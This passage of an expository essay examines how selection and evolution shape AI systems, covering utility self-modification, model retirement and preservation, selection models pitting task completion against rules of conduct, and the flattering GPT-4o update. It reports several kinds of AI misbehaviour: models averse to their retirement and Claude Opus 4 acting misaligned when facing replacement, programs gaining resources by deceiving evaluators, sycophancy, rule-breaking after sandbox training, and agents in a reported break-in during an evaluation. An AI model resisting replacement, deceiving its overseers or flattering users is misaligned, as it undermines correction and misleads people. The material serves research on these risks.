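7. Only evolution can therefore sustain superintelligence, and an evolved superintelligence will put its own persistence above everything else.

Menezes illustrates the fourth step with a puzzle in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid. The utility is 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they are not, where n is the number of steps taken. In his example the shortest solution takes two steps and earns 98. If the machine can rewrite its utility function to return infinity, it has no reason to solve the puzzle.

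He also concludes that stronger protection of the function would make a designed machine more dangerous. The better people protect the function, the longer the machine will remain both active and more capable than they are, and the more likely it is to start an evolutionary process before it breaks the protection.

The weak point is the fourth step, because the machine has to choose before it has the new function. Under its current function, solving the puzzle is worth 98, while rewriting the function leaves the tiles out of order and is worth −1 if the rewriting counts as a step. Rewriting has infinite value only if the machine evaluates each future by the function it would have in that future.

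Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Exceptions include a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows formally that the type of agent it defines will not choose to modify its utility function.

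Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when this reply succeeds. They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. For example, a father offered a drug that would make him blissful and indifferent to his children would refuse it if he judged by what he cares about now, but would take it if all he wanted was to feel satisfied.

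Menezes is therefore wrong that altering the function is always the best move, but he may be right about some designs. A machine trained with a reward signal might come to pursue the signal itself, and tampering with the signal would then count as success. The reply describes the kind of agent engineers should want, but it does not show that they know how to build one.

Even a machine that did rewrite its function would not necessarily become inert. If every outcome is worth infinity, doing nothing is no better than doing anything else, so the machine's next action depends on how its program breaks ties.

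The sixth step has a gap too. Evolution gave people hunger, loneliness and lust, as Menezes says, and some people ruin their lives with drugs that satisfy such feelings directly. Selection does not stop an individual from doing this, and only makes the tendency rarer over generations if those who have it leave fewer descendants. An evolved superintelligence with no rivals and no offspring would not be under this pressure, but a designed machine might be, since its owner would probably replace it with a working one if it went inert. The important question is whether selection continues, which a machine's origin does not determine. Menezes himself says the argument may fail if something fundamental about conscious beings' behaviour can't be explained as maximizing utility.

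### Copying the demands instead of the brain

A more modest argument for survival starts from the variety of living things. Page (2026) points out in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* that the human brain evolved through one particular history under biochemical constraints, so much of what it does is incidental. Bees, jellyfish and amoebae meet the basic demands of staying alive with very different machinery. An engineer should therefore copy the demands and leave open how the machine meets them.

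Page proposes that any adaptive system must perform six operations: match its effort to the situation, pick out what matters, judge what is good or bad for it, keep track of where it is, tell itself apart from its surroundings, and adjust to experience. It must also have something at stake. A machine that had to find its own electricity would meet this condition, but a thermostat does not, because it keeps working even when it fails to keep a room warm.

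On this theory, several familiar faults of language models come from missing operations. A model that invents facts, for example, fails to separate information it has from information it lacks. Page admits that these faults also have ordinary engineering explanations and calls the theory a working hypothesis. The theory predicts that the six operations work only as a set, so it would be false if engineers could add them one at a time and each worked without the others.

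Page also suggests that specification gaming is common because developers supply a machine's values from outside. The Space Invaders experiment casts doubt on whether giving a machine a stake in its own survival would fix this. The organisms in that experiment had such a stake, and they still avoided winning the game. A stake in survival may make a machine's behaviour more coherent from its own point of view without bringing it any closer to what people want.

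In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), Pierre-Yves Oudeyer rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence. Ants solve problems of living in extreme climates and chemical conditions that people handle badly, so human intelligence is not very good by an ant's standards. He sees human intelligence as suited to a particular niche, not as general. In that niche, other people matter enormously, and the rules keep changing because each generation passes on its inventions to the next.

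This partly restores the case for studying people. If an environment's demands shape intelligence, a machine meant for human society has to meet that society's demands, which include understanding language and guessing what others are trying to do. It will have to deal with many of the same problems we do, though it doesn't need a brain like ours. Oudeyer models how infants learn, including their curiosity, and thinks AI researchers have neglected the social skills children have before they can speak well.

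### Survival without intelligence or benefit

Most surviving organisms are simple. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years without neurons, and tapeworms do well without a gut. Page chose his six operations partly by asking whether an amoeba could perform them, so a machine that had all six might be no cleverer than an amoeba. In Tierra, selection for small size removed nearly three quarters of the original program.

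Defenders of the idea can reply that competition creates harder problems. Ray thought that adaptation to other organisms drives the growth of diversity and complexity more than adaptation to the physical surroundings does. Each new parasite in Tierra changed what a host needed to survive. But the arms race also produced cheats a third of the length of the original program, and in each run that selected for small size, programs eventually reached a minimum length. Competition may favor small, fast and numerous organisms as much as intelligent ones.

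Environments that require intelligence are hard to find. The games that Schmidgall and Hays used were demanding because people had designed them to be, and a developer who chooses an environment for the abilities it requires is still setting a target. The alternative is to simulate a world rich enough to produce intelligence without anyone planning it, which again raises the problem of the enormous amount of computation needed to repeat evolution.

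A machine that is intelligent and good at surviving might still be of no use to anyone. Weeds and the influenza virus are also very good at surviving. Ray described Tierra's programs as "wild" algorithms that did no useful work. He kept them on a simulated computer partly because self-copying programs that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate. To make them useful, he planned to insert pieces of ordinary software into them and give them processor time according to how well that software worked, which he recognized would be artificial selection.

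## Human decisions to keep, copy or retire systems

Ray's plan to give programs processor time for useful work would have let them survive much as sheepdogs do, because people found them useful. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, suggested in 1863 that all machines survive this way. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler had obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about machines and evolution.

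### Butler's argument

Butler suggested that usefulness to people had played the same part among machines as natural selection among plants and animals. His example was the watch, which he described as a little animal descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to use watches, he wrote, clocks might become extinct. He expected the process to end with machines in charge, for roughly these reasons:

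1. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best.
2. It suits people to have machines that run and regulate themselves, so they keep adding to this power.
3. Self-regulation will become to machines what intellect is to people.
4. Machines will therefore surpass us one day, and we will be to them what horses and dogs are to us.

Butler thought the machines would probably treat us kindly, since they would need us to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He nevertheless called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, we were already slaves. The letter is partly a joke (he mentions our desire for "a fertile union between two steam engines"). His own example also weakens the argument about slavery. He pointed out that a great many people would die if Britain lost all its other animals, but depending on animals does not make people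 their slaves.

His better point is that people can each choose the machine that suits them and end up with a result that none of them chose. But the comparison with living things needs more care, because watches don't reproduce. A new watch resembles an old one because a watchmaker copied the design. Designs can pass from one piece of software to the next much more directly.

### Models retired for cost

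Under Lewontin's conditions, retiring a chatbot counts as selection only if the decision depends on a trait that copies or successors can inherit. Every running copy of a chatbot uses the same weights, the numbers set during training, so inheritance is nearly perfect until retirement stops the copying.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to how many there are. If a company retires every model at the same age for this reason, it isn't selecting among them, because their traits don't affect when they are retired.

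Anthropic's public list, *Model deprecations*, comes fairly close to such a rule. It sets the earliest retirement date for each active model about a year after release. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about fourteen months, but Claude Haiku 3, a small, cheap model, lasted about two years. If it lasted longer because it was cheap to run, and developers built later models in the same way, then selection favoured models that are cheap to run. The list doesn't include a reason for the difference, which could as easily be an accident of timing.

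Retirement may also come too late to change what later models are like, just as a ram's death after it has sired its last lamb doesn't change how many descendants it leaves. Anthropic recommends a replacement for each model it retires, so by then the developers have usually carried over whatever they wanted from the old model.

### GPT-4o and its admirers

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users, some of whom had grown attached to the model, protested strongly, and the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company's reason was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, although the figure would probably have been higher if everyone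 had been able to.

After the February decision, developers could still use the model through the API, which lets other programs call OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as the date the remaining versions leave the API.

Whether the protests amounted to selection for a trait depends on what the users wanted to keep. The Decoder says GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style. If OpenAI kept the model because users wanted this style, then people selected for it, and the running copies inherited it through the weights for another six months. But subscribers also told OpenAI that they needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model. That reason would have protected a blunt model just as well, since anyone who has built their work around a model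 needs time to leave it.

The style will last only if later models inherit it some other way. A developer who noticed the protests might train new models to be as warm as the old one, and their warmth would then come from the developer's design rather than from the old model itself. A model can also replace another without inheriting its style. TecAdmin reports that from 1 December 2026 Google would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to newer models, which would then serve its customers whether or not they resemble it.

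### Weights in storage

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. Anthropic sees drawbacks to cutting off access, because some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and the models might conceivably have interests of their own. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had also resorted to misaligned behaviour when it faced replacement and had no other way to object. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

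A stored model, like a seed in a vault, has no offspring while it is there but can start again later with all its traits intact. It survives as a file, though its fitness is zero if we count only running copies. Anthropic's policy is to keep all its released models, so selection among them begins when somebody decides which ones to bring back or leave running.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it and developers can request access, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company cited the model's honesty, playfulness and emotional sensitivity, which had made many users fond of it. It also arranged for Opus 3 to publish weekly essays for at least three months, after the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*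 notes that Anthropic's retired models are normally no longer available to the public.

Anthropic's promise to keep Opus 3 is a clearer case of selection than GPT-4o's reprieve, because Anthropic chose the model for its character and every running copy has that character. The company made no such promise for other models, and it retired seven more between February and the end of November 2026. It still hopes to make past models publicly available again eventually.

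In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to retiring models at all. Starlight reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are less so, perhaps because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. This trend could result from training rather than selection, since Anthropic has said that it wants to train models to relate to retirement more positively.

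### Successors trained on a model's answers

A retired model can still influence a new one if developers train the new model on the old model's answers. The new model then learns from text instead of copying weights, which is how smaller models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It can pick up knowledge, style and mistakes, but only to the extent that they appear in the answers.

People can also select which of the old model's answers its successor imitates. Suppose the old model ends 20 per cent of its answers with a question, and developers keep 60 per cent of those answers and 30 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, they keep 120 that end with a question and 240 that don't. A successor that faithfully imitates the answers they kept will end a third of its own with a question. Butler had asked "what machine dies entirely in every part at one and the same instant?" Here the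 developers may switch the old model off the same day, but its lineage continues, changed by selection.

In Lamarckian inheritance, parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare it mathematically with Darwinian evolution, in which individuals pass on only what they inherited. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare at the start, because selection can only multiply those that exist. Lamarckian adaptation avoids this delay because individuals learn from their environment and pass on the improvement. Training a successor on a model's best answers can work in this way, because those answers also reflect habits the model picked up from its users' instructions. Lo and Zhao also prove, however, that when an evaluator scores variants against the wrong target, searching through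 more of them only brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner.

### Why a lineage does best by splitting

People usually want more than one thing from a machine, and these can conflict. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out what selection favours when they do. They imagine many copies of an assistant facing the same decision, such as whether to send somebody a sensitive document. Sending it completes the task, and withholding it follows a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that takes that action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

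Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in 20 per cent, in random order. If a share f of the copies does the task, the lineage's size changes by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Over a large number of generations, T, the lineage grows by a factor of about

m^T × f^(0.8T) × (1 − f)^(0.2T).

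Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the growth rate:

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope, 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), is zero, so 0.8(1 − f) = 0.2f and f = 0.8. A copy in this lineage earns a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, whereas a copy that always does the task earns one with probability 0.8.

The table shows ten generations, eight of which reward the task, when m is 2.

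| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a copy earns a reward | Final size as a multiple of the starting size |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A lineage that always does the task loses every copy in the first generation that rewards conduct, which arrives after five generations on average. It has about an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten generations without such a loss, and if it does, it grows 1,024-fold. Its average growth over all possible histories is 110-fold, but this average is misleading because no copies are left in about nine histories out of ten.

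Brennan and colleagues prove that the share that makes a lineage grow fastest equals the frequency with which the environment rewards the task. A lineage that splits in any other way loses growth equal to the KL divergence between the environment's frequencies and its own. If people never reward the task in some situation, the best share in that situation is zero.

The result depends on every copy facing the same judgment. If each copy served a different customer who judged it independently, 80 per cent of the copies doing the task would earn a reward in every generation, and always doing the task would be best. If the judgment is shared in only half of the generations, the best share of copies doing the task is 88 per cent, and if it is shared in a tenth of them, 97 per cent.

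This result also depends on failure leaving no copies. If a copy that breaks the rule still leaves a tenth as many copies as a rewarded one, the best share rises from 80 to 89 per cent. If it leaves a fifth as many or more, always doing the task is best, so in this example quite mild leniency removes the advantage of good conduct.

Real deployment seems much more lenient than the basic model. A platform that cuts off one misbehaving copy of a chatbot destroys nothing unique, because an operator can start another from the same weights. By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it withdrew all the copies together, whatever each had said to its users, so dividing their behavior between two actions could not have protected them. The basic model fits training better, because a developer may run many attempts and carry forward only the rewarded ones.

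Users might not choose the fastest-growing lineage either. If rewards reflect what users want, splitting the copies satisfies them 68 per cent of the time rather than 80 per cent.

### Three ways to settle a conflict

Designers rarely know in advance how often people will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for designers. The simplest is to always do the task. This is the best policy in what they call a sandbox, an environment for training or testing in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task. Outside the sandbox, a lineage that follows this policy dies out as soon as the environment rewards conduct. The researchers suggest that this is one way to interpret the July 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. But they acknowledge that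 the incident does not show that selection of this kind produced the agents' behaviour.

A designer could instead give the two aims fixed weights. If u is the value of the task and c the importance of the rule, the agent does the task with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−(au − bc))),

where a and b are the weights. Since this is never exactly 0 or 1, some copies take each action and the lineage survives. However, a sufficiently valuable task outweighs any rule. In the researchers' simulation, the weights that fitted best were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. With these weights, an agent facing a rule of importance 2.5 breaks it 0.5 per cent of the time for a task worth 1, 29 per cent of the time for a task worth 3, and 78 per cent of the time for a task worth 4. People in the simulation never reward breaking this rule. Setting a to zero would stop the agent from responding to the task's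 value, but it would then do the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

An agent that learns can keep a separate record for each situation. If a situation has come up n times and the environment rewarded the task on k of them, the agent does the task with a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability starts at 50 per cent and is 75 per cent if the task was rewarded on eight of the first ten occasions. If people never reward the task, the probability falls to 0.7 per cent after 139 occasions. The formula does not include the task's value, so raising that value does not make the agent more likely to do the task where people don't reward it.

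In a simulation with 144 situations, a task-only lineage lasted 1.6 generations on average. The fixed-weight policy's logarithmic growth was 0.074 per generation below that of the best possible policy, and the learned policy's was 0.005 below after 20,000 generations. Over 100 generations, the first gap leaves a lineage less than a thousandth as large as the best one, and the second leaves it about 61 per cent as large. But the learned policy began worse than the fixed-weight one and took about 1,260 generations to overtake it, and in a completely new situation it chooses at random. The comparison also doesn't rule out that a more flexible score could avoid the faults of fixed weights.

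Selection can produce the same rule even when no lineage learns anything. Suppose a population contains lineages with every fixed share from 0 to 1, in equal numbers. After one generation that rewards the task, each lineage's size is proportional to its share, and the population's average share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent that learns from one such occasion also moves its share to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. Brennan and colleagues prove that the population's average and the agent's share continue to agree as more results come in.

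### How later training undoes good conduct

When people supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning "socialization". Suppose an assistant has received a certain request 100 times, and people have rewarded it each time for refusing. It now grants the request with a probability of 1/102, or about 1 per cent. A developer then trains the assistant in a sandbox that rewards it every time for granting the request. After n occasions in the sandbox, the probability is (1 + n)/(102 + n), which reaches a half when n is 100, so reversing the habit takes as many occasions as teaching it did.

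The first violation comes much sooner than the reversal of the habit. The chance of a violation is 1/102 on the first occasion, 2/103 on the second, 3/104 on the third and so on, and these small chances add up. An evaluator who checks one copy on each occasion will more likely than not see a violation within 12 occasions. If people have rewarded 1,000 refusals instead of 100, reversing the habit takes 1,000 sandbox occasions, but the first violation is likely within 37, or within 4 if the evaluator checks 100 copies on each occasion. An agent can therefore look reliable on average and still break the rule somewhere soon after its training changes.

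A learner that forgets is less protected against losing good habits. If it moves a tenth of the way toward each new result, a sandbox reverses its habit within 7 occasions, however much good experience came before. But it also adapts faster when people change their minds. Such an agent has to keep returning to an environment where people reward good conduct, because no single course of training will last.

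### When a fixed prohibition is better

The learned policy always has some chance of breaking a rule, because its formula never reaches zero. Over 139 occasions when people want the assistant to withhold a document, it sends the document 4.5 times on average. A designer can reduce that average to 0.014 by giving the policy a strong initial bias, equivalent to about 10,000 occasions that rewarded withholding. A fixed prohibition reduces it to zero, and later training cannot undo the prohibition.

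The prohibition is the best choice in the model if the designer is certain that people will never reward the task. The case for it is stronger if a single violation could end the whole deployment, perhaps because a regulator would step in. Even with the strong bias, 100 copies have only about a 25 per cent chance of getting through the 139 occasions without a violation.

A mistaken prohibition also wipes out a lineage in the model. If people reward sending the document 5 per cent of the time, a lineage that never sends it dies out after 20 occasions on average. The strong bias is nearly as dangerous in a small population. With 100 copies, an unbiased learner has a 92 per cent chance of surviving 139 occasions, while the strongly biased learner has a 0.1 per cent chance, because on most occasions none of its copies sends the document.

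This danger seems exaggerated for real assistants. An assistant that wrongly withholds a document annoys somebody, but its operator seldom deletes it for that. Brennan and colleagues consider a case where a copy that refuses a rewarded task still leaves half as many copies as one that does it, while rule-breakers still leave none. They show that always refusing is then best whenever people reward the task in no more than half of generations. Their model also leaves out the option of asking the document's owner first, which would often be better than either a ban or a guess based on experience.

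### Experiments with small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in the same simulated environment to see whether they would behave like the counting rule. Each network received the value of the task and the importance of the rule, and produced a probability of doing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned by REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Some of each kind trained only on the latest result, while others replayed their whole history. After 20,000 generations of human rewards, the networks spent 3,000 generations in a sandbox.

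| Network | Growth lost per generation, before the sandbox | Rate of breaking rules in the sandbox |
|---|---:|---|
| Predicts rewards, full replay | 0.0011 | 12% after 21 occasions |
| Predicts rewards, latest result only | 0.13 | Over 97% after 3.5 occasions |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 1.1 | 0% |
| REINFORCE, latest result only | 1.3 | 100% after 10 occasions |

The rule-breaking rates cover the situations in which people never reward the task, and the numbers of occasions are averages per situation. Networks that trained only on the latest result quickly lost their good conduct, which suggests that developers should mix examples of good conduct into later training for performance.

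The REINFORCE networks, whose training was closest to how developers train many assistants on results, came close to always taking the action the environment rewarded more often, rather than matching the environment's frequencies. That strategy is best for a single copy, but in the model it is fatal for a lineage. Yet the REINFORCE network with full replay kept every rule in the sandbox, so a user might well prefer it to the network that came closest to the ideal split. It did worse in unfamiliar situations. When the task was twice as valuable as any it had met in training, it broke a rule 69 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the predicting network with full replay.

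A network that takes two numbers as input is much simpler than a language model, and nobody has tested these predictions on a deployed language model. The theory also assumes that agents cannot deceive their judges and that people's standards do not change in response to the machines, although a companion paper by Lo and Zhao models humans and machines as two interacting populations. Brennan and colleagues have proposed an experiment on a language model whose weights anyone can download. They would raise the value of the task while keeping the rule the same, vary the order of human and sandbox training, and compare models that replay their history with models that don't.

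## Traits that selection favours without anyone asking for them

In Brennan and colleagues' model, people reward machines for either doing the task or behaving well, so selection acts on traits they have judged. But choosing a machine for one trait also selects its other traits. If an owner keeps the chatbots that cost least to run, and those chatbots are careless, the owner ends up with careless chatbots without having preferred carelessness.

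### The Price equation

George Price, an American who moved from chemistry to evolutionary theory, published an equation in the early 1970s that covers such side effects. It gives the change in a population's average for any trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

- z is the trait, such as accuracy, and z̄ is its average over the population.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
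- w is a variant's fitness, here the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is negative if variants with more of the trait leave fewer copies.
- Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its copies.
- E means the average over all the parents.

A trait's average can change because some variants leave more copies than others, which is the first term, or because copies differ from their parents, which is the second.

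Suppose an owner has ten agents and wants to save money, but has no view about errors. Six of the agents answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, and the owner makes one copy of each. The other four answer 20 per cent correctly but cost half as much to run, so the owner makes two copies of each. Every copy is exact, so the second term is zero. Average accuracy is 62 per cent and average fitness is 1.4. The average of fitness times accuracy is 0.6 × 1 × 90 + 0.4 × 2 × 20 = 70, so the covariance is 70 − 1.4 × 62 = −16.8. Dividing by 1.4 gives a change of −12 points, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A direct count gives the same result, since the new generation has six accurate agents and eight inaccurate ones.

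The trait in the equation can also be fitness itself. With exact copying, average fitness then changes by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, so it never falls. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.40 to 1.57 in the same round that accuracy falls.

The equation follows from its definitions alone, and critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more revealing way. That seems a fair defence here, because the equation draws attention to a number that the owner could have measured and probably didn't. But Frank accepts that the abstract equation doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. To conclude that a second round would take accuracy in the example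 down to 39 per cent, we must also assume that the inaccurate agents keep leaving twice as many copies.

### A market in arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced a side effect of this kind with real language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. In each round they all got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

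Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer carried a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote cost 1 unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt.

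The experiment also included a neutral condition without money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
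| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The second market priced only tokens, and accuracy fell sharply. Language models do long multiplication better when they write out the steps, and an agent that uses fewer tokens usually does so by skipping them. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than from either market.

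Late agents in the first market had prompts with instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the second had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

The neutral condition corresponds to the second term of the Price equation. Random removal gives no trait an advantage, so any steady trend must come from the rewriting. Accuracy in this condition rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was significant at the usual 5 per cent level on its own, but not after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for having run twelve tests. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, or Claude may tend to write more careful prompts when asked for a variation.

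Because of this possible bias, it is fairer to compare the markets with the neutral condition at the end. The fine for errors left accuracy 27 points above neutral and the charge for tokens left it 57 points below, and both differences are significant. The agents fined for errors also used more tokens than the neutral ones, but that difference could easily be chance. So selection explains the collapse in accuracy under the token charge better than it explains the full rise under the fine.

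Pilgrim and colleagues designed the experiment so that agents could not work out that brevity was rewarded. An agent received its prompt, the problem and a tool for submitting the answer. It never learned the payment rule, its balance or whether its answer was right, and it had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts did not know the payment rule either. Agents also did not have to prosper for brevity to spread. In the last round of the token market, the average agent was still heading for bankruptcy, with 100 units coming in and about 160 going out, and brief agents spread because they went broke more slowly.

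The experiment shows that an incentive can work without anyone inside the market understanding it, which an argument from incentives would leave open. One could still object that the result is obvious, since a market that charges for working and pays for wrong answers will get wrong answers. The researchers also chose a correlation that everyone in the field knew about, tuned some of the settings in a pilot, and used one model and one kind of problem.

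### The tree of designs

In that experiment, each new agent was a rewording of an old one. A machine that designed its own successor might change almost everything in one step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to this case. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can undo an earlier one. Harris instead places programs on a tree that branches forever, where each program proposes successors with certain probabilities and no path leads back to an earlier design. People do not control what a program proposes, but they do control its fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to its descendants.

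A program's own fitness says little about its long-term success, because its successors may be much better or worse. Harris therefore defines the lineage exponent:

g = limit of (f₀ × f₁ × … × fₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s grows

Here f₀ is the program's own fitness, f₁ is the average fitness of its immediate successors, and so on for s generations. The exponent is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation, where such a limit exists. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is 3 times the size of B's. After ten, A's lineage is still 3 times its starting size, while B's is 512 times its starting size. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's lineage takes over, although an evaluator comparing the two programs at the start would have chosen A.

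Fitness can fall over time. If every program proposes exactly one successor and each successor is slightly worse, people have nothing to choose between, and fitness can drop to zero. Fisher's theorem does not rule this out because it assumes exact copying. When successors differ greatly from their parents, the second term of the Price equation can outweigh the first. A fall is not always a bad sign, since a design that does worse today may be a necessary step toward a much better one.

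Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has a finite upper limit and a condition he calls η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more locked copies.

The proof works because a good design, once found, can no longer disappear. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 passes 1 per cent of its offspring into a locked line, and everything else in the population has a fitness of 1.5. The locked line starts at odds of 1 to 99, but those odds grow by a factor of 4/3 each generation, so it makes up more than half the population after 16 generations. If an even fitter program appears later, its locked copies overtake the earlier ones. A developer could try something similar by always running unmodified copies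 of each design alongside its successors. Storing old weights would not meet the condition, because the locked copies have to keep reproducing.

Under the weaker condition that each program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever. Even under locking, high fitness guarantees little if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, since a few such programs may still appear when nearly all the others are close to maximum fitness.

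### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one that a program earns by real ability and one that it earns by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that the two vary independently, so a deceptive program is no more or less likely than an honest one to design an able successor. Under locking, with limited fitness, the population then approaches the maximum of both, because the total must reach its highest possible value and can do so only if each part does.

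For example, suppose ability can contribute up to 6 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. The most able honest program has a fitness of 6. A slightly less able one that deceives as well as possible has 5 + 3 = 8. If both simply copy themselves, the deceiver's descendants outnumber the honest program's by about 18 to 1 after ten generations. In the long run, both lose to a program that has the maximum of both traits and a fitness of 9.

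The result assumes that deception raises fitness. If evaluators catch deception often enough, and withdraw computing power when they do, it lowers fitness and, by the same theorem, selection favours honesty. Harris also leaves out communication between programs and any strategic response to what people do. Evidence about real approval is needed to establish whether deception raises fitness in practice.

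### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had earlier blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

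In this episode, approval influenced both training and release. During training, it helped determine which answers became more probable. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI replaced the old version with it because of the favourable signals from users. Nobody had asked for flattery at either stage, and OpenAI's written principles discouraged it.

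Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how such training can make a model agree with users' mistakes. They consider training that raises a learned reward, r, while penalizing the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of agreement then changes by

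Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E(e^(βr)).

This has the same form as the first term of the Price equation, with answers in place of organisms and e^(βr) in place of fitness. If a model agrees with a mistaken user 40 per cent of the time, and e^(βr) is 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for the rest, training raises the rate to 50 per cent. If the model never agrees with mistaken users, this training won't make it start, because there is no variation for the reward to act on.

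To see how often real rewards favour flattery, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, and correction did on the rest. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, flattery rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

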